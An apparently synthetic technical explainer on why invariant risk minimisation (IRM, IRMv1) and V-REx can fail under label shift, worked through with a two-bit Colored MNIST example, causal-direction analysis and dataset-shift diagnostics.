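# Label shift combined with spurious correlation: why invariance-based domain generalisation fails when class balance differs between domains

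## Background: learning from several domains, and the two penalties

Domain generalisation means training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on a new source, with no data from that source available during training. For instance, a model that learns to read scans from four hospitals should also work in a fifth. Each source is a domain (many papers write "environment") with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody knows in advance how the new domain will differ from the earlier ones.

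Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are two training methods for this problem. Both compare the training domains and add a penalty that should make a model drop any pattern whose link to the label changes between domains. They became known through the Colored MNIST benchmark, in which the two classes are equally common in every domain, as they seldom are in real data. When one class dominates the first domain and the other dominates the second, a model trained with either method can still rely on the pattern the penalty was meant to remove.

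### Risk, and features that do not last

The risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss on data from that domain:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $P_e$ is the domain's joint distribution and $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error or cross-entropy. Domain generalisation aims for low risk in the worst domain that might occur, and the training domains are only a sample of the possible domains.

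Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores domains. It pools all the data and minimises the average loss. This is sound if new data come from the same mixture, but otherwise ERM has a well-known weakness, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can get a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes the mechanism as a two-step shortcut in which the network picks up a simple pattern that fits most of the training examples and memorises the minority that contradict it. The network can therefore reach zero training error without learning what a cow looks like.

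The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that its association with the label changes between domains, while the animal's outline is a stable feature, whose relation to the label should carry over to new domains. Both predict the label, so nothing distinguishes them within a single pool of data. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping data from different sources separate instead of following the standard practice of shuffling it together. Suppose that cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The association between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them. This difference is the only evidence the method needs, and it is lost when the data are shuffled together.

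### Colored MNIST

To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task out of MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps:

1. Digits 0–4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5–9 get the provisional label 1.
2. A random quarter of the labels flip. The result is the final label, so the digit's shape now agrees with the label in only 75% of cases.
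3. Each image gets a colour, red or green, according to its final label, but with some errors. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain.

The label noise in step 2 makes the task hard because it leaves colour a better predictor than shape in both training domains. Colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape 75%, so any method that only minimises training error will use colour. In the test domain, the colour rule learned in training is wrong 90% of the time. No classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy above 75%, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit. The two classes are about equally common in all three domains.

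Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits so that every claim can be checked by hand. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.75. The colour bit $X_2$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other. With squared loss, ERM's best prediction is the average label for each combination of bits in the pooled data, which is 0.89 when both bits are +1 and −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. When the bits conflict, the prediction takes the sign of the colour bit. If colour reverses, so that it equals $Y$ with probability 0.1, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss (half the squared error) is then 0.985, about twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

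### IRM: one classifier that is optimal everywhere

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total risk under a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

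The same $w$ has to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier is the conditional expectation of the label, so $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ must be the same in every domain for every feature value $h$ that occurs in all of them. The constraint does not apply to values that occur in only one domain.

In the two-bit task, a representation that keeps only colour breaks this rule. When colour ($X_2$) is +1, the label is +1 with probability 0.9 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier can be optimal for both. A representation that keeps both bits also breaks it. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the label is +1 with probability 0.25 in the first domain and 0.43 in the second. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies the rule, because when shape is +1 the label is +1 with probability 0.75 in both domains.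 Discarding both bits satisfies it too, but the result carries no information about the label, so the risk term favours keeping shape.

The constrained problem is very hard to solve as it stands, because checking each constraint means solving an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they named IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

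Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. Fixing $w$ loses little generality, since a flexible $\Phi can absorb any rescaling. The gradient measures whether scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the domain's risk. If it is zero in every domain, a different multiplier would not lower the risk in any of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the ordinary risk.

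A predictor that uses only colour outputs $c\cdot X_2$. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at $w=1$ is $c^2-c\,m_e$, where $m_e$ is the average of $X_2Y$ in the domain. This average is 0.8 where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and 0.6 where it agrees 80% of the time. Apart from $c=0$, the gradient is zero only at $c=0.8$ in the first domain and only at $c=0.6$ in the second. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data has $c=0.7$, which gives gradients of −0.07 and +0.07 and a total penalty of 0.0098. For a predictor that uses only shape, the average of $X_1Y$ is 0.5 in both domains, so $c=0.5$ makes the penalty zero. The shape predictor has a higher total risk, 0.75 against 0.51, so its IRMv1 objective is the lower of the two only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

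IRMv1 imposes a looser condition than IRM, and it can fail for that reason even when classes are balanced. Kamath and colleagues found a case where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. A predictor that relies on colour more than ERM's does has zero gradient in both domains, and IRMv1 selects it because its training risk is low. With colour reversed, its loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the true invariant predictor. With the Colored MNIST rates (75% for shape, 90% and 80% for colour), the exact zero-gradient condition combined with the risk term selects the shape predictor, so any failure that appears after the class balance changes has another cause.

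### V-REx: equal risk everywhere

The second penalty drops representations and classifiers altogether and looks only at how large the risks are. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed to minimise

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ for the number of training domains. With $\beta=0$ this is ERM. As $\beta$ grows, the method puts more and more weight on making the risks equal, even if that means doing worse in the domain where the model was doing best. Their reasoning is geometric. If the risk changes between two training domains, it will probably change further in the same direction when the test domain exaggerates the difference between them. A model whose risk is flat across the training domains has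 less to lose.

Colour fails this test for an obvious reason: it is a better guide in one domain than in the other. The colour predictor with $c=0.7$ has a risk of 0.185 where colour agrees 90% of the time and 0.325 where it agrees 80% of the time. The shape predictor has a risk of 0.375 in both. Its variance is zero, and it beats the colour predictor once $\beta$ exceeds about 49. The result does not depend on choosing a convenient rival. Consider any predictor that treats the two classes symmetrically, with output $a$ when both bits are +1, output $b$ when shape is +1 and colour −1, and the same values with the sign reversed for the opposite inputs. Writing out the two risks and setting them equal gives

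$$(a-b)(a+b-4)=0$$

Outputs between −1 and 1 cannot sum to 4, so $a$ must equal $b$, which means colour does not affect the output.

The argument assumes that predicting from the stable feature, shape, is equally difficult in every domain. Krueger and colleagues acknowledged that V-REx cannot distinguish a domain where the model has learned too little from one where noise makes the labels intrinsically harder to predict. Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption because every domain has the same 25% label noise and the same mix of classes.

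### What the methods scored

The accuracies published from 2019 to 2021 made both penalties look like solutions. Krueger and colleagues kept the IRM settings and changed only the penalty.

| Model | Training domains (%) | Test domain, colour reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (in the form IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
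| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM's test accuracy was close to the 10% that a rule based only on colour would get. With either penalty, accuracy on the training domains was about 16 points lower than ERM's, but test accuracy came within a few points of a network trained on images without colour. However, Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen the settings by looking at test accuracy.

IRM scored much lower in reruns from 2026. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports accuracies of 72.5%, 73.3% and 10.2% for IRM, depending on which of the three domains was unseen, with settings chosen on the training domains alone. The last figure is what a classifier would get by relying on colour in a domain where colour is right 10% of the time. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used 5,000 images per training domain and reports that IRM averaged 21.3% on the reversed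 domain, below ERM, with wide variation between runs.

There is also recent evidence in IRM's favour. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, then reversed them at test time. They trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. They too chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on the reversed data, so the result is little evidence that a practitioner could find that weight without such data. It does suggest that the penalty can remove a shortcut when its weight is set well. All three datasets were balanced, with the same class proportions in every domain.

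### Label shift and the two-bit example

Arjovsky and colleagues noted that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve their Colored MNIST benchmark as well as IRM, because the digit shapes and the class proportions both "happen to be identical across environments". The class balance, written $\pi$, is the share of a domain's examples that belong to the positive class. Label shift means that $\pi$ differs between domains while the distribution of the stable feature within each class stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of influenza. During an outbreak, a larger share of the people who cough have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. The paper's definition fixes the distribution of the whole input within each class. That condition is unlikely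 to hold with a spurious feature present, because colour's link to the label changes between domains too. Class balance can also differ because the stable feature is more common in one domain than in another, and this case needs different treatment.

The two-bit task includes label shift once the probability of each label can vary by domain. Wang and Veitch (2022) make only this change in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. They still draw the label first, then draw shape and colour independently of each other given the label. They use four training domains. Two are enough here, so domains A and B below are their first two, with the class names swapped.

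| | Domain A | Domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (class balance $\pi$) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The agreement rates hold within each class as well as overall. In domain A, for instance, 90% of the positives have the positive colour and 90% of the negatives have the negative colour. Multiplying the rates gives the full contents of each domain. Per 10,000 examples, the numbers of positives and negatives with each combination of bits are:

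| Shape, colour | A: pos. / neg. | B: pos. / neg. | Test: pos. / neg. |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 6,075 / 25 | 600 / 450 | 375 / 1,125 |
| +, − | 675 / 225 | 150 / 1,800 | 3,375 / 125 |
| −, + | 2,025 / 75 | 200 / 1,350 | 125 / 3,375 |
| −, − | 225 / 675 | 50 / 5,400 | 1,125 / 375 |

In the test domain, as in Colored MNIST, a rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time and a rule that follows colour is right 10% of the time. Shape is as reliable as before, and colour still varies between the training domains by the same amount. With equal class balance, that variation was enough for both penalties to single out shape. The remaining question is what changes when A is 90% positive and B is 90% negative.

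## Two ways in which class balance can differ between domains

In the two-bit task, domain A has more positives than domain B because the positive label itself is more common there. Class balance can also differ because a cause of the label is more common in one domain. For example, cataracts are more frequent in a town with many old people, even if the risk at each age is the same as elsewhere. Both processes change the class balance, but they leave different probabilities unchanged.

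### Which probability stays fixed

Let $S$ be the stable feature (shape, in the example) and $Y$ the label. Label shift changes $P_e(Y)$ and keeps $P_e(S\mid Y)$ fixed, whereas covariate shift in the stable feature changes $P_e(S)$ and keeps $P_e(Y\mid S)$ fixed. Terminology differs between fields. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls label shift "prior probability shift". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call it "prevalence shift" and call covariate shift "population shift".

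Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the difference. Under label shift, the probability that an example with a positive shape has a positive label is

$$P_A(+\mid S=+)=\frac{0.9\times0.75}{0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25}=0.964,\qquad P_B(+\mid S=+)=\frac{0.1\times0.75}{0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25}=0.25$$

An example with a positive shape probably has a positive label in A and a negative one in B. For a negative shape, the probability of a positive label is 0.75 in A and 0.036 in B. Someone who saw only the shape would be right most often by always answering "positive" in A and "negative" in B.

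Wang and Veitch also built a version of the task with the order reversed. They draw shape first, with a frequency that depends on the domain, then let the label agree with shape 75% of the time, and finally draw colour from the label. If positive shapes make up 90% of A and 10% of B, an example with a positive shape has a positive label with probability 0.75 in both domains. The class balance still differs, because A is $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=70\%$ positive and B is 30% positive.

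| Per 10,000 examples | Label shift, A | Label shift, B | Covariate shift, A | Covariate shift, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive shape: pos. / neg. labels | 6,750 / 250 | 750 / 2,250 | 6,750 / 2,250 | 750 / 250 |
| Negative shape: pos. / neg. labels | 2,250 / 750 | 250 / 6,750 | 250 / 750 | 2,250 / 6,750 |
| Class balance $\pi$ | 90% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Probability of a positive label, given a positive shape | 0.964 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
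| Probability of a positive shape, given a positive label | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.25 |

The last two rows mirror each other. Shape agrees with the label in 7,500 of the 10,000 examples in every column, so the accuracy of a rule based on shape does not indicate which process produced the data.

### Prior, shape and colour as separate terms

In both versions shape and colour are independent once the label is known, so the log-odds of a positive label split into three terms:

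$$\log\frac{P_e(+\mid x_1,x_2)}{P_e(-\mid x_1,x_2)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e}}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P_e(x_1\mid +)}{P_e(x_1\mid -)}}_{\text{shape}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P_e(x_2\mid +)}{P_e(x_2\mid -)}}_{\text{colour}}$$

For an example with a positive shape and a positive colour, the terms are:

| | Prior | Shape | Colour | Total | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
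| Label shift, A | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 5.49 | 0.996 |
| Label shift, B | −2.20 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.571 |
| Covariate shift, A | 0.85 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 0.964 |
| Covariate shift, B | −0.85 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 0.923 |

Under label shift, the shape term is constant and the prior term changes by 4.39 between the domains, more than five times as much as the colour term. Under covariate shift, the prior term also changes, but the shape term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sum of the prior and shape terms is therefore 1.10 in both domains, and the colour term accounts for all of the remaining difference between them.

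### Three causal families

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) distinguished predicting an effect from its cause from predicting a cause from its effect. The causal direction determines which probability stays fixed and which changes, because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effect. This reasoning leads to label shift if the label is the cause, as *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) explains, and to covariate shift if the input is the cause.

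Wang and Veitch extend the idea to data with spurious features. They assume hidden factors $Z$ that affect the input but not the label, such as the lighting when a nurse photographs a patient's retina. Another hidden variable, $U$, influences both $Z$ and the label. The domains differ only in the distribution of $U$, which changes how strongly $Z$ is associated with the label. $S$ is the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect.

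They proved that only three families of causal diagram satisfy these assumptions. Either the label causes $S$ or $S$ causes the label. If $S$ causes the label, $U$ can act on the label directly or by way of $S$. It cannot do both, because it would then distort the relation between $S$ and the label. Each family implies a different independence, written here with $E$ for the domain and $\perp$ for "is independent of":

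| Family | Causal order | Independence | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | $U\to Y\to S$ | $S\perp E\mid Y$ | Within each class, $S$ has the same distribution in every domain |
| Confounded-descendant | $U\to S\to Y$ | $Y\perp E\mid S$ | For each value of $S$, the label has the same probabilities in every domain |
| Confounded-outcome | $S\to Y\leftarrow U$ | $S\perp E$ | $S$ has the same distribution in every domain |

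The anti-causal row contains label shift, and conditional-invariance methods try to enforce its independence condition during training. Wang and Veitch's example is a model that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere, but the lighting differs between clinics and may be related to how well the patients can see. The confounded-descendant row contains covariate shift in the stable feature. The example for this row is a diagnosis based on many medical tests, some measuring causes of the disease and others its effects.

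Their example of a confounded outcome is a model that predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful. People who read about books may be more cheerful than people who read about electronics, and more likely to click "helpful" on a review of the same quality. Class balance would then differ even if good reviews were equally common in both domains. This third way for class balance to differ is the hardest to handle, because the probability of the label given $S$ also changes between domains. Without further assumptions, there may be no fixed predictor that works in every domain.

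Wang and Veitch state the theorem for any representation that $Z$ does not affect. This is too broad for the confounded-descendant family, where the independence holds for $S$ as a whole but can fail for a representation that discards part of $S$. For example, in the covariate-shift version of the two-bit task, colour does not affect a representation that discards both bits. That representation is constant, so conditioning on it leaves the label positive 70% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, and the label still depends on the domain. The other two independences still hold when a representation discards part of $S$.

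### Why balanced Colored MNIST fits both readings

In the Colored MNIST recipe of Arjovsky and colleagues, shape generates the label, while in the two-bit version of Kamath and colleagues, the label generates shape. With balanced classes, the two recipes give the same data. Shape and label are both positive with probability 0.375, both negative with probability 0.375, and each of the two ways they can disagree has probability 0.125. Swapping shape and label leaves these numbers unchanged, so the probability that either one is positive given that the other is positive is 0.75.

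Since the frequencies of shape and label are also the same in every domain, both conditional probabilities are constant. Wang and Veitch point out that one can therefore read the balanced task as either anti-causal or confounded-descendant. Shape also satisfies the third independence in the table, because half the examples in each domain have a positive shape. A method can therefore pass the benchmark by enforcing an independence that would be wrong for the data it is later applied to.

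Once the class balance changes, the two conditional probabilities can both stay constant only in a special case. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that label shift and covariate shift can both hold if the input completely determines the label. The shape term in the log-odds is then infinite, so no finite prior can alter the answer. Many image tasks come close to this, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cow. But the prior's effect shrinks slowly as the labels become less noisy. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time instead of 75%, a positive shape would still mean a positive label with probability 0.999 in A and 0.917 in B. The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST makes the gap between domains much larger than it would be for clean digits.

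### Disease and scan

Deciding which shift applies to real data starts with the direction of causation. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. If so, the image is a cause of the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a laboratory's biopsy result, so with biopsy labels the disease causes the image. But the edit could change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", so with visual labels the image causes the label. The same photographs can therefore fall under either kind of shift, depending on how they were labelled.

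The way examples enter a dataset can also change the class balance, so causal direction alone does not determine whether a difference is label shift or covariate shift. Suppose one clinic refers only the most suspicious-looking lesions for biopsy, while another refers nearly all lesions. A larger share of the first clinic's biopsies will find cancer. If the clinics choose purely by appearance, a lesion of a given appearance is equally likely to be cancer in both datasets. The difference between the datasets is then covariate shift, even though the disease causes the image. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) likewise says that covariate shift normally implies that the inputs cause the label, unless sampling changed the input distribution.

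Choosing examples by their label, in different proportions for each domain, creates label shift regardless of the causal direction between image and label. For example, a team might collect 9,000 positives and 1,000 negatives for one domain and the reverse for another. Castro and colleagues warn that class rebalancing during training can accidentally create label shift too. If selection depends on both the image and the label, it can create a new spurious association between them.

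For some labels, it is unclear whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. A label taken from a radiologist's report seems to be an effect of the scan, but Castro and colleagues note that the radiologist may also have seen blood tests, which could have influenced the report more than the scan did.

### A review and its rating

Text raises the same difficulty. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, contrast two labels for reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the votes. A star rating expresses what the reviewer already thought, so the opinion behind the rating causes the text. For helpfulness votes, the correct independence condition also depends on whether the spurious link comes from a hidden common cause or from how the data were selected. Their guarantee for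 new domains assumes that the class balance stays the same.

Ratings may well not come before text. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe three possible histories in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*. A customer may choose a rating and then write a review to justify it, or write about the experience first and then decide on a rating. Or an annotator may read the review later and guess the rating. In the first case the rating causes the text, and in the other two the text causes the rating.

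A year later, *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tried to sort existing reviews by whether the text led to the rating or the rating led to the text. It relied on a finding from psychology that quick judgements give extra weight to the most intense moment of an experience and to its end. The researchers scored the sentiment of every sentence in each review of at least five sentences. They counted the text as the cause if the rating was closer to the average over all sentences, and the rating as the cause if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this method, the text was the cause in 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews.

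These figures are weak evidence about any particular review. Nobody could ask the customers what they had done, and the method assigns every review to one side, so an uninformative measure might also produce a near-even split. But if the data are a mixture, a change in the share of five-star reviews need not match either kind of shift exactly.

### Labels that annotators assign

When people label existing examples, the input comes before the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) classifies language tasks by which came first. If writers state their intent and then write a message, predicting the intent means inferring a cause from its effect. If other people read the message and label its intent, the message is the cause and the label is its effect. Question-answering datasets also differ in this order. Annotators wrote questions to fit given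 answers for one well-known dataset, and found answers to existing search queries for another.

Arjovsky and colleagues present the disagreement about MNIST itself as a dialogue between two fictional students. One repeats the view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels, which makes the task anti-causal. The other replies that most image datasets contain human annotations, so the pixels cause the label. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first refers to the digit the writer meant and the second to the digit a reader saw. For clear handwriting, these two labels almost always agree, and the shape nearly determines either one.

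Labels assigned by annotators support the assumption of covariate shift only if the annotators apply the same rules everywhere. Hospitals may use different grading scales or employ readers with different levels of experience. A hospital whose readers label scans positive more readily will have more positives among identical scans, so $P(Y\mid S)$ changes and the case resembles the confounded-outcome family. Castro and colleagues call such differences in labelling annotation shift, and see no clear remedy except calibrating the labels or annotating the data again.

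### What evidence would tell the shifts apart

Suppose we know only that 70% of labels in A and 30% in B are positive. Covariate shift produces these percentages if positive shapes make up 90% of A and 10% of B, and label shift produces them if $\pi$ is 70% in A and 30% in B. Under covariate shift, a positive shape has a positive label with probability 0.75 in both domains, whereas under label shift the probability is 0.875 in A and 0.5625 in B.

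Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that applying a label-shift correction to covariate shift can badly damage a model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Under covariate shift, a model based on shape alone would correctly give a positive shape a probability of 0.75 in A. Adjusting it for B's class balance would lower that to 0.36, although the correct figure in B is still 0.75.

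If the stable feature $S$ were known, labelled data from both domains would show which kind of shift had occurred, because one could check whether $P(S\mid Y)$ or $P(Y\mid S)$ stayed constant. But IRM is used because nobody knows which part of the input is stable, and a wrong assumption about the shift can lead to choosing the wrong part. In the covariate-shift version of the task, 96% of positives in domain A and 25% in domain B have a positive shape, while 90% in A and 80% in B have a positive colour. Anyone who assumed label shift would conclude that shape was the spurious feature.

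Tests on the whole input avoid having to choose a feature. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each kind of change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total change between two labelled datasets splits in two ways:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}+\mathrm{KL}_Y=\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}+\mathrm{KL}_X$$

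They estimate the terms by training classifiers to guess which dataset an example came from, then test whether each one is zero. For the two-bit task, the exact values for B relative to A are:

| Change in | Label shift | Covariate shift in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Class balance, $\mathrm{KL}_Y$ | 1.76 | 0.34 |
| Inputs within each class, $\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}$ | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| Inputs, $\mathrm{KL}_X$ | 0.90 | 1.76 |
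| Label given the input, $\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}$ | 0.90 | 0.04 |

No entry is zero, because colour's link to the label also changes between the domains. With enough data, the tests would reject both pure label shift and pure covariate shift in both versions of the task. The sizes of the entries are more informative, since the near-zero entry shows which probability would have stayed constant without colour.

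The method of Roschewitz and colleagues has the same problem. They estimate the class balance of the new data, resample the old data to match it and compare the two sets again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence. This is a sound test for label shift when nothing else has changed, and it needs no labels from the new domain. They mistakenly define prevalence shift as keeping $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed, but the procedure depends on $P(X\mid Y)$ being fixed. In the two-bit task, resampling would leave a difference in colour alone under label shift, and in both shape and colour under covariate shift. The covariate shifts in their experiments were changes of scanner, patient sex or data source, so the results do not show whether the method can distinguish a change in a stable feature from a change in a spurious one.

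Even the sizes in the table help only because colour changes little between the domains. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in A and 10% in B, the change within each class under label shift would be 1.76, as large as the change in class balance. The statistics would then no longer show which probability stays fixed for the stable feature. Better evidence would come from records of how each domain's examples were chosen, who labelled them and what the labellers could see.

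## One optimal classifier for all domains: how IRM breaks

Exact IRM requires a representation under which the label has the same conditional probabilities in every training domain. In the balanced two-bit task, keeping only shape satisfies this requirement, and so does discarding both bits. Neither works when A is 90% positive and B is 10% positive. A positive shape means a positive label with probability 0.964 in A and 0.25 in B, so no single prediction for that shape is optimal in both domains. If the representation discards both bits, the best constant prediction is 0.9 in A but 0.1 in B.

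### Why no representation satisfies exact IRM

A representation of two bits sorts the four combinations of shape and colour into groups and treats each group as a single value. There are 15 possible groups. Kamath and colleagues listed the average label of each one for the balanced task and found that five do not depend on the domain. Under label shift, none of the 15 has the same probability of a positive label in A and B. These are the most natural ones:

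| Group of examples | Probability of a positive label, A | Probability of a positive label, B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive shape | 0.964 | 0.250 |
| Negative shape | 0.750 | 0.036 |
| Positive colour | 0.988 | 0.308 |
| Negative colour | 0.500 | 0.027 |
| Shape and colour agree | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Shape and colour differ | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| All examples | 0.900 | 0.100 |

In every group, the label is positive at least 24 percentage points more often in domain A. The shape probabilities differ by 0.71 between the domains and the colour probabilities by 0.68 and 0.47, so by this measure colour is slightly more stable than shape.

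The cause is the prior, because the odds of a positive label are the prior odds, $\pi_e/(1-\pi_e)$, times a factor that depends on the feature value. For shape, that factor is the same in both domains, but the prior odds are 9 in A and 1/9 in B, so the odds of a positive label differ 81-fold. They also differ 81-fold for any other representation that satisfies conditional invariance, unless it determines the label completely. A representation could satisfy exact IRM only if its factor changed enough between domains to cancel this difference, and colour's factor changes far too little. The exemption for feature values that occur in only one domain does not help, because all four combinations of bits occur in both A and B.

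Wang and Veitch also concluded that, for anti-causal problems in general, usually no representation satisfies the IRM constraint, because the class balance shifts. They expect the same for their confounded-outcome family. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) states that when class balance is equal across domains, among predictors that the spurious factors do not affect, the one with the lowest risk in any training domain has the lowest risk in all domains. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise name stable class proportions as the condition for using IRM on an anti-causal task. One of their three tasks, guessing a film's genre from its plot description, is anti-causal.

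Even a small difference in class balance violates the constraint. If A were 51% positive and B 49%, an example with a positive shape would have a positive label with probability 0.757 in A and 0.742 in B. Random sampling alone causes differences of this size. When Kamath and colleagues changed the shape and colour rates of three balanced domains by at most half a percentage point, only the predictor that outputs zero for every input satisfied the exact zero-gradient condition. Any usable method therefore has to tolerate small violations, but the change from 0.964 to 0.25 is a large one.

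Under covariate shift in shape, by contrast, the probability of the label given the shape stays the same across domains, so exact IRM permits the shape representation even though the class balance differs.

These results assume a loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, for which the best prediction is a probability or an average. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that exact IRM selects colour on balanced Colored MNIST if the loss only counts errors. In both training domains the best guess follows colour whatever the shape, so one classifier is optimal in both. Label shift breaks even this looser version, because the best guess for a negative shape with a positive colour is "positive" in A and "negative" in B, and grouping that combination with others can't remove the conflict.

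### Why IRMv1 still accepts shape

Someone training with IRMv1 will not notice that the exact problem has no solution, because the penalty tests only whether multiplying all outputs by a constant would lower a domain's risk, and some predictors pass this test in both A and B.

Suppose the model outputs a logit $f(x)$, the log-odds of a positive label, and let $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ turn it into a probability. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient that IRMv1 squares is

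$$g_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,\big(\sigma(f(X))-\mathbf{1}[Y=+]\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[Y=+]$ is 1 for positive labels and 0 for negative ones. Consider a predictor that outputs $+t$ for a positive shape and $-t$ for a negative shape. The sign is right for 75% of the positives and 75% of the negatives, so it is right 75% of the time whatever the class balance. The gradient reduces to

$$g_e=t\,\big(\sigma(t)-0.75\big)$$

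It is zero when $\sigma(t)=0.75$, that is, when $t=\log 3\approx1.10$. This value does not depend on the class balance, so the shape predictor with logits $\pm\log 3$ has zero penalty and a risk of 0.562 in every domain.

Yet this predictor is far from optimal in either domain. Its average predicted probability is 0.6 in A, where 90% of labels are positive, and 0.4 in B, where 10% are. Adding a constant to its logits, positive in A and negative in B, would lower both risks. The IRMv1 penalty does not detect this because it measures only how the risk changes when the logits are rescaled, not when a constant is added to them. For the same reason, a predictor whose logits are always zero also has zero penalty, even though the resulting probability of 0.5 is a poor guess in both domains.

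IRMv1's constraint is looser than exact IRM's even when classes are balanced. Label shift gives an extreme example, in which many predictors satisfy IRMv1's constraint although none satisfies the exact one.

Arjovsky and colleagues justified the single multiplier by proving that a linear predictor is optimal on some linear representation in every domain if and only if the gradient of its loss along the predictor's own direction is zero in every domain. The theorem allows any linear representation, including a single number. A representation that kept shape and a constant as two separate features would expose the missing shift. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that generalisation to new domains depends on whether richer representations of this kind exist.

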